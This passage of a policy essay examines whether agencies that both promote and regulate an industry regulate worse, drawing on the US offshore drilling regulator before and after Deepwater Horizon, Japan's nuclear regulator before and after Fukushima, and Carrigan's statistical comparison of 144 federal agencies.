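Carrigan first argues that the revenue and offshore staff had too little to do with each other for one job to corrupt the other. In September 2008, Louisiana had 69 percent of MMS's engineering and investigation staff and 63 percent of its scientists, but only 0.4 percent of its accounting and budget staff. Colorado, where Revenue Management had its own managers, had 56 percent of the accounting and budget staff and about 5 percent of the engineers and investigators.

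The two divisions struggled even to share data. Auditors found in 2008 that when companies corrected their production figures, Offshore Energy did not pass the corrections to the staff who checked royalties. If offshore staff had been bending their work to raise revenue, they would presumably have passed the corrections on.

MMS's revenue division was the one in trouble, which would be surprising if the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue. Between 1986 and 2009 GAO, Congress's audit agency, wrote 34 reports mainly about MMS's revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore energy. Some of the worst misconduct also occurred in a revenue programme that took royalties as oil and gas instead of cash.

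Congress responded to the revenue failures by giving Revenue Management more money. Its staff grew from 466 to 691 between 1983 and 1997. Over the same period, Offshore Energy's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, and its budget fell by 38 percent after inflation. Carrigan compared budgets in the six years when MMS officials had to explain revenue problems to the main House oversight committee with those in 20 other years. After a hearing, Revenue Management's yearly budget change was about $9.4 million higher than Offshore Energy's. In the other years it was about $0.5 million lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

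In a regression covering 1983 to 2009, each extra dollar for the Revenue Management division was associated with about $2.10 less for the Offshore Energy division. After 1997, when Congress let MMS spend some of its rental income on its main offshore programmes, the figure dropped to about 65 cents. Carrigan concludes that the divisions competed for money. The regression is weak support for this because it has just 27 yearly observations, and two budgets that trend in opposite directions will appear linked even if neither affects the other. Moving money between the two divisions also can't by itself explain a loss of about two dollars for each dollar gained.

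The budget rivalry, if it was real, is mixed evidence for Carrigan's argument. It suggests that inspectors were not working for the tax collectors, but also that a joint agency let Congress repair tax collection at the regulator's expense. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Carrigan told a seminar that the imbalance may have influenced MMS's priorities.

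He has a better answer to the complaint that MMS was partly funded by its own receipts. The money came from rents on leases that were not yet producing, so approving a well that struck oil would eventually end the rent on that lease. Congress also fixed in advance how much rent MMS could keep. In fiscal 1998 the agency expected to send the Treasury $27 million in rent above that amount, so selling one more lease would not have raised its budget. Offshore Energy still needed a steady supply of leases to collect rent, so its funding did depend on leasing, though not on royalties.

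Carrigan accepts that his evidence on daily operations does not rule out a conflict among MMS's most senior officials, who dealt with both revenue collection and safety. Congress's silence about offshore regulation is also weak evidence that MMS regulated well, because few people were checking. But critics have little evidence that revenue collection influenced safety decisions, and Carrigan gives several independent reasons to doubt that it did.

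### The leasing conflict and political demand

Carrigan's second argument concerns the three programmes inside Offshore Energy, where no such distance existed. He argues that if the division had to favour one duty, it favoured development because, from the mid-1990s, Congress, successive presidents and the public all wanted more oil. He doesn't deny that leasing and safety could conflict within the division, or claim that MMS regulated well.

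The table shows the number of congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified, excluding budget hearings. A hearing could cover several subjects. "Evaluation" means identifying areas for exploration.

| Years | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing | Evaluation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1985 | 25 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| 1986–1989 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
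| 1990–1993 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 1994–1997 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1998–2001 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2002–2005 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2006–2009 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Regulation came up at 21 hearings in the first 12 years and at none of the 35 held after 1997. Legislation also shifted toward promoting drilling. The Deep Water Royalty Relief Act of 1995 suspended royalties on new deep-water leases in much of the Gulf. The average water depth of Gulf oil production increased by less than four feet a month in the five years before the act and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after. A 2006 law ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year, including 5.8 million where Congress or the president had previously banned leasing.

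Presidents of both parties supported more offshore drilling. George W. Bush reopened most offshore areas to leasing in 2008, as far as his own powers allowed. Barack Obama announced an expansion of offshore exploration weeks before the spill and said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". In Gallup polls, Americans who prioritized the environment over economic growth outnumbered those who prioritized growth by almost four to one in 1991, but by early 2010 slightly more people chose growth.

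Carrigan also uses the budgets of the three offshore programmes.

| Programme | Average yearly change, 1983–1996 | Average yearly change, 1996–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | −2.1% | +2.3% |
| Leasing and environmental | −5.8% | +3.7% |
| Resource evaluation | −7.2% | +3.7% |

He reads the faster growth in the two lower rows after 1996 as a sign that politicians had come to care more about development. This is the weakest part of his case, because those programmes were recovering from much deeper cuts, as he partly acknowledges, and over the whole period the regulatory programme went from the smallest of the three to the largest. The budgets do show that the regulator had slightly less money in 2009 than in 1983, after inflation, while the industry it oversaw had moved into much deeper and less familiar water.

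Some of the conduct that critics called laxity also has an innocent explanation. The number of companies producing in the Gulf roughly doubled between 1985 and 1992, as small firms bought ageing leases from large ones. With fewer staff, MMS concentrated its inspections on the newcomers, which it thought riskier. It developed deep-water standards jointly with the large companies because nobody, including MMS, knew how to work at such depths. The safety record seemed to justify this approach. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels from 1965 to 1970 and only about 10,000 from 1992 to 1997. But a record of small spills is weak evidence about the risk of a rare, enormous one, as Carrigan himself points out.

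His evidence that politicians wanted more drilling is convincing. It is less clear that they or the public wanted weaker safety checks, since a government can lease more of the seabed and also hire more inspectors. The Gallup question did not mention drilling safety. In a separate Gallup poll in March 2010, 50 percent of respondents prioritised energy production and 43 percent prioritised the environment, but by the end of May the environment led by 16 points. Many people may have favoured drilling because they believed it was safe.

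Political demand and agency structure can also work together. The division that regulated drilling also had to meet the 2006 deadline for lease sales, and its managers could do so partly by giving less weight to their scientists' warnings. A separate safety bureau would have had no leases to sell, but the same Congress and president would have set its budget and chosen its leaders. Carrigan doubts that such a bureau would have acted very differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's delay in closing Davis-Besse supports his view somewhat, though one case isn't enough to tell how much separating the two duties would have helped offshore.

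### The critics' reply

Honigsberg argues that Watt's own choices undermine the case for combining the duties. If combining regulation with revenue collection improved management, Watt should have done it for onshore oil and gas too, but he left onshore regulation with the Bureau of Land Management and gave MMS only the revenue. This is a fair challenge, but the onshore arrangement had problems too. A committee appointed by the interior secretary found in 2007 that MMS often received incomplete or incorrect data about onshore production from the other agencies. Neither Honigsberg nor Carrigan compares onshore and offshore safety, which would be a more direct test.

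Honigsberg's history may also be wrong. He writes that before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management regulated offshore drilling and the Geological Survey only collected the revenue, so Watt created the conflict by merging them. But according to Carrigan, the Survey already supervised offshore leases and collected royalties through the same regional offices. If Carrigan is right, the revenue conflict existed before MMS, and the 1982 design reduced it.

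Honigsberg doubted that Salazar's reform would work either, because the government still wanted its $13 billion a year from oil and gas and many of the same supervisors might staff the new bodies. He also noted that the revenue office reported to one assistant secretary, while the leasing and safety bureaus both reported to another. Interior thus separated revenue from the other two functions more than it separated leasing from safety, although there was little evidence of harm from the revenue role and a conflict between leasing and safety was more plausible.

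### The separate safety bureau

BSEE did not sell leases, but its oversight was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that more than four years after its creation, the bureau still investigated accidents under policies from before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. It had hired a consultant to develop enforcement tools but had not used them.

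The audit also reported that in February 2015 BSEE put its environmental staff back under regional managers without assessing the risk. BSEE had made these staff report to headquarters because investigators concluded in 2010 that MMS's focus on development might have weakened environmental protection. The reversal is consistent with the multitask model, in which a regulator with only a safety duty may still neglect the parts of that duty that are hardest to measure.

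GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) called for stronger commitment from Interior's leaders, and that year GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programmes. GAO removed it in 2021, according to Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* credits a programme of more than 180 actions under Scott Angelle, director of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

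Some problems outlasted that programme. In April 2021 GAO criticised BSEE for failing to monitor pipelines on the Gulf seabed adequately, according to Morgan Lewis' *GAO Finds Offshore Pipeline Oversight Lacking* (2021). A later audit found that BSEE rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for plugging old wells and removing old platforms. The auditors called its citations "essentially warnings", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO*.

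These audits show that removing the promotion duty did not produce a strong regulator within five years, and perhaps not within ten. They don't show that separation was useless, because nobody knows how an agency with both duties would have done over the same period. They also mostly examine procedures, which may improve or worsen without immediately affecting accidents.

### Interior rejoins leasing and safety

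The first Trump administration considered merging the two offshore bureaus, and the second announced on 3 April 2026 that it would, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives the new agency all the functions of both bureaus and leaves the revenue office separate, to avoid future conflicts of interest.

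Interior's main reason for the merger is efficiency. The order states that the split duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, and made it harder to send people where Interior needed them. Carrigan had warned in 2012 that dividing offshore work could bring back the coordination failures of the 1970s. Some people with long experience of the offshore programme agree. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy (2026) calls fragmented regulation a significant safety risk. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe attributes the merger to a long-discussed wish for efficiency, not to pressure from oil companies. The order also gives a promotional aim, stating that the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

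The order gives no example of an accident or an unsafe decision that the split caused. It argues that the split was unnecessary because reviews of Deepwater Horizon blamed operational failures by companies, not defects in MMS. But a better regulator might have prevented a blowout even if companies caused it. According to GAO, Interior's own safety board also found in September 2010 that promoting oil and gas might have overridden MMS's duty to protect the environment.

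Opponents have overstated their case too. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the 2010 split to an independent commission, but Salazar ordered it months before the commission reported. In July, senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

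Much of the pressure on safety work came before the merger. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, reported that the two bureaus had 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026. The new agency must also oversee a larger leasing programme and the country's first offshore mining industry. The staff cuts support Carrigan's view that a separate regulator is still exposed to politics. Yet separation may have made it easier to raise safety concerns. Bikales (2026), in *Federal safety regulator warns his office can’t keep up*, reported that in late 2025 the top federal safety regulator for offshore drilling in Alaska warned other agencies that his office lacked the staff to oversee even existing operations. He might have found this harder to say if his superiors had also had to deliver lease sales.

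Existing regulations remain in force under the order. But by early August the Department of the Interior had proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, its second attempt under Trump to relax those requirements (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The department said the change would reduce unnecessary burdens and reflect newer technology.

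The merger does not have to put safety inspectors under leasing managers. The order gives the new agency's director until April 2027 to decide its structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. Interior could keep the two staffs separate within one agency, as Watt's department did with the tax collectors in 1982.

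## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan has already tried keeping a separate safety staff inside an organisation that promotes the industry, as Interior may now do offshore. From 2001 to 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated nuclear power from within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted it. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, parliament replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside METI, and adopted a rule to stop its staff from moving back to METI.

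### A regulator inside the energy ministry

The government created NISA as a safety reform. In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. The Science and Technology Agency had licensed the plant without properly assessing its hazards, and its inspections had missed breaches of the licence. In January 2001 the government moved regulation of fuel plants to METI, whose predecessor had licensed commercial reactors since 1978.

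METI set up NISA as its nuclear regulator. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* places NISA inside the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the branch of METI that planned the national energy supply and managed nuclear policy. About 90 of NISA's first 260 staff came from the Science and Technology Agency, whose oversight had just failed at Tokaimura. An outside body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's reviews and could require reports from it. The arrangement looked sound enough that an international review team commended Japan in 2007 for updating its framework.

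NISA had its own name, staff and legal functions, but its budget and most of its officials' careers depended on METI. Sekine reports in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that 354 METI employees were on loan to NISA in February 2012. Officials on loan could expect to return to METI, so one who held up a reactor might end up working for the people whose plans he had upset.

### Five decisions before the accident

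The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Without cooling, fuel melted in three reactors. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Parliament appointed its own commission of inquiry, with the power to demand documents. It held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The evidence is much stronger for its criticisms of some decisions than of others.

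The most damning evidence concerns blackouts, in which a plant loses its power supply. According to NAIIC, NISA told the power companies that they did not need to consider blackouts because the probability was small, then asked them to write the report justifying that conclusion. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get this evidence after NISA failed to answer several requests. The exchange shows that NISA gave way to the companies, but it does not show that METI told it to.

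The delay in earthquake reinforcement is well documented, but its effect on the accident is uncertain. NISA ordered companies to check their plants against earthquake guidelines that the Nuclear Safety Commission had revised in 2006. TEPCO's deadline was June 2009, but the company privately moved it to January 2016. By the time of the accident, it had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down. NISA knew the work was necessary but did not press for it. TEPCO later attributed the accident to the tsunami alone. The commission that investigated the accident suspected that the shaking had also damaged one reactor, but could not confirm this because nobody could go inside.

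It is also well established that NISA knew about the tsunami risk, but not why it failed to act. From 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that even a smaller one could disable the cooling pumps and damage the cores. NISA wrote no rule and gave no specific instructions. It also kept no records of its evaluations and published nothing about them, so outsiders had no chance to object and investigators had little evidence to examine. It adopted a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for estimating wave heights without checking it, although the power companies had improperly influenced the choice.

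NISA also failed to pass on to TEPCO some protective measures from an American security order issued after the September 2001 attacks. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. It blamed the regulators' poor attitude to foreign knowledge. That is a serious failing, but it is not much evidence that promotion outweighed safety.

The last decision was to let companies set their own measures against severe accidents. A Nuclear Safety Commission panel had endorsed this in 1991, ten years before NISA existed. By 2010 the regulators were leaning towards binding rules, and the power companies' federation lobbied hard to slow them down because the companies feared lawsuits and expensive changes to existing reactors. The lobbying is good evidence of industry pressure. The regulators' shift also suggests that a regulator inside METI could move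 towards stricter rules, though here it moved too late.

### How much the ministry explains

The commission said that NISA's place in METI made matters worse, but not that it was the sole cause. It put much of the blame on the regulators' lack of expertise, which left them dependent on the companies and willing to let the companies apply rules voluntarily. It also noted that the regulators had told the public the plants were safe, so a tough new rule would imply that they had been wrong and could help opponents in court. A regulator with only a safety duty can also resist new rules that cast doubt on its past approvals.

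The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and had no promotion duty, but it also went along with the delays. Its failure makes it hard to blame the ministry alone, though the comparison is imperfect because the commission could only advise and had about 90 staff. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, Japan had a second reviewer but not a second advocate, because nobody in the system gained by finding evidence that the companies had left out.

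In his foreword, the inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed broader cultural habits such as deference to authority, and added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. His commission still recommended a regulator independent of promoters, operators and politicians. Such habits could limit what moving the regulator to another ministry would achieve, but they also make independence more important, because deferential officials are less likely to challenge a superior who wants the reactor running.

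The case is therefore strong evidence that a separate name and staff are not enough, but weaker evidence about how much safer Japan would have been if the same people, still relying on company data, had worked in a different ministry.

### The no-return rule

The NRA opened in September 2012. One purpose of its founding act, as translated by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), is to solve the problems that arise when "a single government organization" both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. The NRA belongs to the Environment Ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners exercise their powers independently. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament. Nobody who works for a nuclear company or its trade body may serve. The prime minister can generally dismiss a commissioner only for incapacity or misconduct, and only with the consent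 of both houses. This is now much stronger protection than members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have.

Independent commissioners would not have changed much if their staff were still METI officials on temporary loan. Sekine reported that the government's first plan would have stopped only seven senior officials, in an agency of 485, from returning to ministries that promoted nuclear power. METI staff on loan to NISA were expected to make up more than 70 percent of the new agency. The government feared that nobody would join if they could never go back, and the agency expected to hire only 12 people of its own in the first year.

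A similar rule had already failed in finance. When Japan separated its financial regulator from the Finance Ministry in 1998, it barred the regulator's senior officials from returning to the ministry, but one did in 2009.

Parliament passed a stricter rule on staff transfers than the government had planned. The rule, set out in the Stimson Center's *Act No. 47 for Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2024), covers all employees, not only senior ones, and bars them from being reassigned to any office in charge of promoting nuclear energy. For the first five years, the act allowed exceptions for a "particularly unavoidable reason", taking account of the employee's motivation and aptitude. It did not limit the number of exceptions. NAIIC had wanted none, but a five-year exception was a reasonable way to get experienced staff quickly, as long as managers used it sparingly.

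The rule targets the right incentive, because an official who can't return to METI has less reason to please it. But it restricts only where staff go next, not where they came from, whom they talk to, or whether regulated companies can lend people to the regulator.

Such loans have grown since 2012, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group. Mitsuta (2026), in *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation*, a Japanese-language presentation for Friends of the Earth Japan, lists 17 people from power companies and their affiliates. Some work in licensing or in offices at the plants. They are a small fraction of the NRA's 1,064 staff, and the rules bar them from work related to their employer and from posts that could approve its applications.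 The loans bring in knowledge that NISA lacked, but part of the regulator's expertise still comes from industry employees who, unlike the former METI officials, expect to go back.

### Restarts and refusals

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By October 2026 companies had restarted 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Owners scrapped many old reactors, and courts and local governments have held up others, so the low number doesn't prove that the NRA is strict.

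The NRA's refusals are better evidence. In November 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga 2 reactor, because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after security failures. The ban kept the plant shut until the NRA lifted it at the end of 2023, although the NRA had approved the design of two of the reactors in 2017. It is hard to imagine NISA taking either step. TEPCO restarted one reactor in 2026. In November it delayed restarting a second after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

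The Hamaoka case shows that the NRA can miss manipulated data. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, manipulated the data behind its estimate of the strongest earthquake the plant must withstand. The NRA accepted the estimate as broadly adequate in September 2023. According to Mitsuta, it learned of the manipulation only because someone reported it in February 2025. The NRA halted its review in January 2026. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that the company later withdrew its applications for two reactors.

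The NRA acted firmly once it knew of the fraud, whereas NISA often failed to act firmly on problems it knew about. But the NRA had relied on Chubu's data, much as NISA had, and separation from METI had not changed that. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the NRA would not check other plants for the time being. A member of parliament had found that at least one of Chubu's three geological contractors had worked at every plant surveyed except one. A single case of fraud is a good reason to check the other plants' data, though it doesn't show that those data are false.

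In a ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) criticises "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats passing as a guarantee of safety. As an alternative, it describes setting a goal, such as preventing harm to residents, and letting the company choose how to meet it. That could make companies think harder about hazards the rules don't cover. But before 2011 Japan left severe-accident measures to the companies, and they did too little, so the approach would need a regulator able to tell when a company's plan is inadequate.

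### Pressure to extend and expand

The hardest test of the NRA's independence concerned how long reactors may run. After Fukushima, parliament added a 40-year limit to the law that the NRA enforces, allowing one extension of up to 20 years with the NRA's approval. In August 2022, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to consider longer lifetimes as part of a return to nuclear power.

The NRA's staff were already discussing longer reactor lifetimes with METI. *Prior Discussions on Extending Reactor Lifetimes* (Matsukubo, 2023), a Japanese-language timeline for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, dates their meetings and calls from 28 July, two months before the commissioners told staff to arrange a hearing with the ministry. The public found out in December, when the group released leaked documents. The following month, NRA staff met a METI official at a Tokyo underground station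 to collect a new set of the ministry's papers. They had thrown away their own copies because they had written notes on them. The group opposes nuclear power, but the NRA acknowledged the contacts.

Yamanaka denied that his staff had done anything to compromise the agency's independence. But in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Press Conference Record* (2022), he announced that staff would have to publish their meetings with any organisation covered by the no-return rule. This filled a gap, because the ban on returning to METI had not stopped officials from settling matters with it in private.

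The Nuclear Regulation Authority did not try to keep the 40-year limit on reactor operation. In its *Answers to Questions* (2023), it cited its 2020 position that how long Japan uses a reactor is a policy choice on which it should give no opinion. Its job was to judge whether each reactor met the technical standards. In February 2023 it approved the change by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the commissioner responsible for earthquake reviews, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not improve safety.

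A law under METI's control now sets the limit, which excludes some of the time reactors spend shut down, so they can run more than 60 years after they opened. The new system took full effect in June 2025 (Kanahori and Kume, 2025, *Japan's Nuclear Policy Marks Dramatic Shift With New Law*). In return, the NRA will now review each reactor after 30 years and every ten years after that, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's forum. If those reviews are rigorous, they may protect the public better than a fixed age limit. But the ministry that promotes nuclear power now controls a limit that parliament had adopted as a safeguard, and the NRA gave it up partly because it took the separation of duties so literally.

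Supporters of nuclear power have also pressed the NRA to work faster. *Proposals to Strengthen Nuclear Safety Regulation* (Japan, 2023) suggests that reviews take so long partly because commissioners examine the details themselves. It recommends that staff draft the decisions and commissioners rule on them, as in the United States. In February 2025 the cabinet dropped its aim of reducing Japan's dependence on nuclear power as far as possible.

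The NRA's treatment of one deadline suggests that it has become more accommodating. After Fukushima it required plants to build backup facilities that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack. When companies asked for more time in 2019, the NRA refused, and a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down the next year. In 2026 it allowed more time. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules on Standards for Commercial Power Reactors* (2026) starts the grace period at the final check of the main plant before use, instead of at the earlier approval of its construction plans. Companies must still build the facilities, but their reactors may run for longer without them. According to Ziegler's *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (2026), the extension averted at least one shutdown.

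## A statistical comparison of 144 US agencies

As part of the same research as his study of offshore drilling, Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies and found that multiple-purpose regulators generally do worse than other agencies. But these regulators scored no worse on their regulatory programmes than on their other programmes, contrary to what the usual story about neglected safety predicts.

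### How Carrigan scored the agencies

Carrigan took his data from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used from 2002 to 2008 to rate nearly every federal programme. OMB examiners and agency staff answered questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the answers on results, because he wanted to know whether agencies met their goals.

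Examiners asked whether a programme was on track to meet its long-term goals, had met its annual goals, had become more efficient, compared well with similar programmes, and had done well in independent evaluations. Each answer scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 (Brown, 2008, *Guidance for Completing 2008 PARTs*). For regulatory programmes, examiners also asked whether the programme had achieved its goals at the least cost to society and maximised net benefits.

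Carrigan used the results scores of 1,062 programmes to give each agency a score from 0 to 100, averaging the scores of the agency's programmes weighted by their funding. He then sorted the agencies by which of OMB's seven categories of programme they ran: regulation, research, loans, services provided directly by federal staff, purchases of assets and services, and two types of grant. He classed agencies that combined regulation with any other category as multiple-purpose regulators.

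### A gap of about nine points

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.30 |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.20 |
| Both (multiple-purpose regulators) | 38 | 47.90 |

The 106 agencies in the first two rows averaged 56.94, about nine points more than the multiple-purpose regulators. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.017).

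The gap might come from something else that the multiple-purpose regulators have in common. Carrigan therefore estimated a regression of the form

score = a + gM + pP + f ln(F) + error

where:

- M is 1 for a multiple-purpose regulator and 0 for any other agency.
- P is the agency's political leaning, from liberal to conservative, as rated by experts in a survey by Joshua Clinton and David Lewis.
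- F is the agency's funding.
- a, g, p and f are numbers that the regression estimates. The important one is g, the difference in score between a multiple-purpose regulator and another agency with the same politics and funding.

Carrigan's estimate of g is −9.5, which is about a fifth of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score. He got the same estimate when he replaced political leaning with a separate term for each department. This version compares agencies within the same department, so it removes the effect of anything they share, such as senior leadership or the interest groups that lobby them.

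The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points in the first version and about 1 to 18 in the second. Individual agencies also differ much more than the groups do. Their scores range from 2.5 to 93.25, and the first version accounts for only 11 percent of that variation. Whether an agency has mixed duties is therefore a poor predictor of how well it performs.

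### Regulation scored no worse than other work

The 38 agencies averaged 49.00 on regulatory programmes and 48.23 on everything else. If they had sacrificed regulation to their other duties, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the rest. Carrigan concludes that the result contradicts the common explanation of recent disasters, in which an agency neglects regulation for another mission.

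The result fits poorly with Biber's argument and the multitask model, which both predict that agencies will perform the favoured duty well at the expense of the other. It fits goal ambiguity better, because staff who are unsure of their priorities may do all of their work less well.

But the two scores should be compared with different benchmarks. Agencies that only regulate averaged 63.30, about 14 points more than the multiple-purpose regulators scored on regulation. Agencies that do not regulate averaged 56.20, only 8 points more than the multiple-purpose regulators scored on their other work. So combining the two kinds of work may have hurt regulation more. This evidence is thin because it depends on 11 agencies. Even the 14-point difference, which is not adjusted for politics or department, would arise by chance 6 or 7 percent of the time.

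The overall gap also has less to do with regulation than it seems, because the 38 agencies' overall scores mostly reflect grants, research, services and other work. Carrigan weighted programmes by funding, and his figures imply that these agencies spent on average only about a fifth of their money on regulation.

Carrigan also checked whether mixing programmes of any kind lowers an agency's score. Agencies that combined direct federal services with other work scored 11 points lower, which was statistically significant. The effects of the other non-regulatory combinations, including those with research, were not significant, so he concludes that mixing in itself is not the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because agencies that combined loans or block grants with other work scored an estimated 7 to 8 points lower, and these estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as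 the one for regulators.

### How much goal ambiguity explains

To test the usual explanation, Carrigan used a survey of federal employees that drew more than 200,000 responses in both 2006 and 2008. Employees rated their agreement with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities." At multiple-purpose regulators, 29.1 percent strongly agreed, compared with 32.3 percent at other agencies. Agencies where more staff strongly agreed also tended to score higher on results.

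The next table shows how the gap changes when Carrigan adds the survey answers to each version of the regression.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Politics and funding | 9.5 |
| Politics, funding and survey answers | 8.2 |
| Department and funding | 9.5 |
| Department, funding and survey answers | 9.5 |

The survey answers account for about 14 percent of the gap in the first version and none of it in the second. This is not surprising, since the answers from staff in the two groups differed by only three percentage points.

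Carrigan tried two other measures of ambiguity, because a crude measure usually explains less of the gap than ambiguity itself does. Using the full range of answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, reduced the gap by 19 percent. Adding two questions about how managers communicate and review the agency's goals reduced it by 9 percent.

None of these questions is about which mission comes first. An offshore inspector could know how inspections serve the agency's safety goal and still not know whether managers would support a decision that delayed a lease sale. Carrigan thinks the word "priorities" in the survey statement covers this kind of doubt, but many employees may have read the statement as being about whether their own job matters. The survey is good evidence that general confusion about goals is a small part of the problem, but weaker evidence about doubt over how to settle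 a conflict between two goals.

Carrigan suspects that poor coordination, the other side of the trade-off in his formal model, explains some of the rest, but he cannot measure it with the ratings.

### Weaknesses in the ratings

A programme could score low for lack of evidence as well as for poor performance. If it had no acceptable performance measures, Brown's guidance required examiners to answer "No" when asked whether it had met its goals. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004) found that almost half of the first 234 programmes were rated "results not demonstrated" because OMB judged their measures or data inadequate. Some of the gap Carrigan found may therefore reflect missing evidence. On Biber's account, the missing evidence could itself result from mixed duties, since agencies have little reason to improve how they measure a goal they neglect.

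GAO also found that the ratings depended heavily on the judgement of OMB staff, who did not always interpret the guidance the same way. Carrigan correctly replies that random errors in the ratings would make a real difference harder to detect but would not create a false one. A systematic bias against multiple-purpose regulators could create a false difference, but it seems unlikely because examiners rated programmes one at a time and had no obvious reason to treat a programme more harshly for belonging to such an agency.

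The evidence of political bias is clearer. Moving two standard deviations towards the conservative end of the expert scale, roughly the distance from the Labor Department to the Interior Department, raised an agency's predicted score by about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain. Conservative agencies might really have performed better, but Carrigan treats the difference as bias by the Bush administration, which ran the ratings. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes that other studies also found that ideology affected how OMB carried out the programme. Carrigan's controls reduce the bias but may not remove it, because the expert scale often gives a whole department a single score.

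Because of the extra question for regulatory programmes, a regulator that imposed strict and expensive rules could also lose points for failing to maximise net benefits, even if the rules prevented accidents. That is a reasonable way to judge a regulator, but it doesn't measure how much harm the regulator prevents.

### What the comparison leaves open

Some multiple-purpose regulators, such as the Internal Revenue Service, have no promotion duty. An average over all 38 agencies will therefore understate the harm of combining promotion with regulation if that combination is especially harmful. If the harm comes instead from having too many kinds of work, the average may not be evidence about promotion at all.

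Carrigan could not follow agencies over time, because OMB updated only some of its ratings each year. He writes that separating the two kinds of work is associated with a 20 percent rise in the average multiple-purpose regulator's score, but he did not observe any agency before and after a split. Congress also did not assign tasks to agencies at random, so the agencies with mixed tasks may have had harder ones.

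He answers one version of this objection. If politicians tend to break up mixed agencies that perform badly, the ones left in the data would be the better performers, and the true effect of mixing duties would be larger than 9.5 points. This argument is sound for agencies that politicians had already split, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of the missions themselves.

The ratings also cannot measure the risk of a rare disaster. A regulator may meet its targets for inspections and permits every year while missing a hazard that later causes a disaster. Carrigan acknowledges that his results don't establish whether agency structure caused the Gulf spill or the Fukushima accident.

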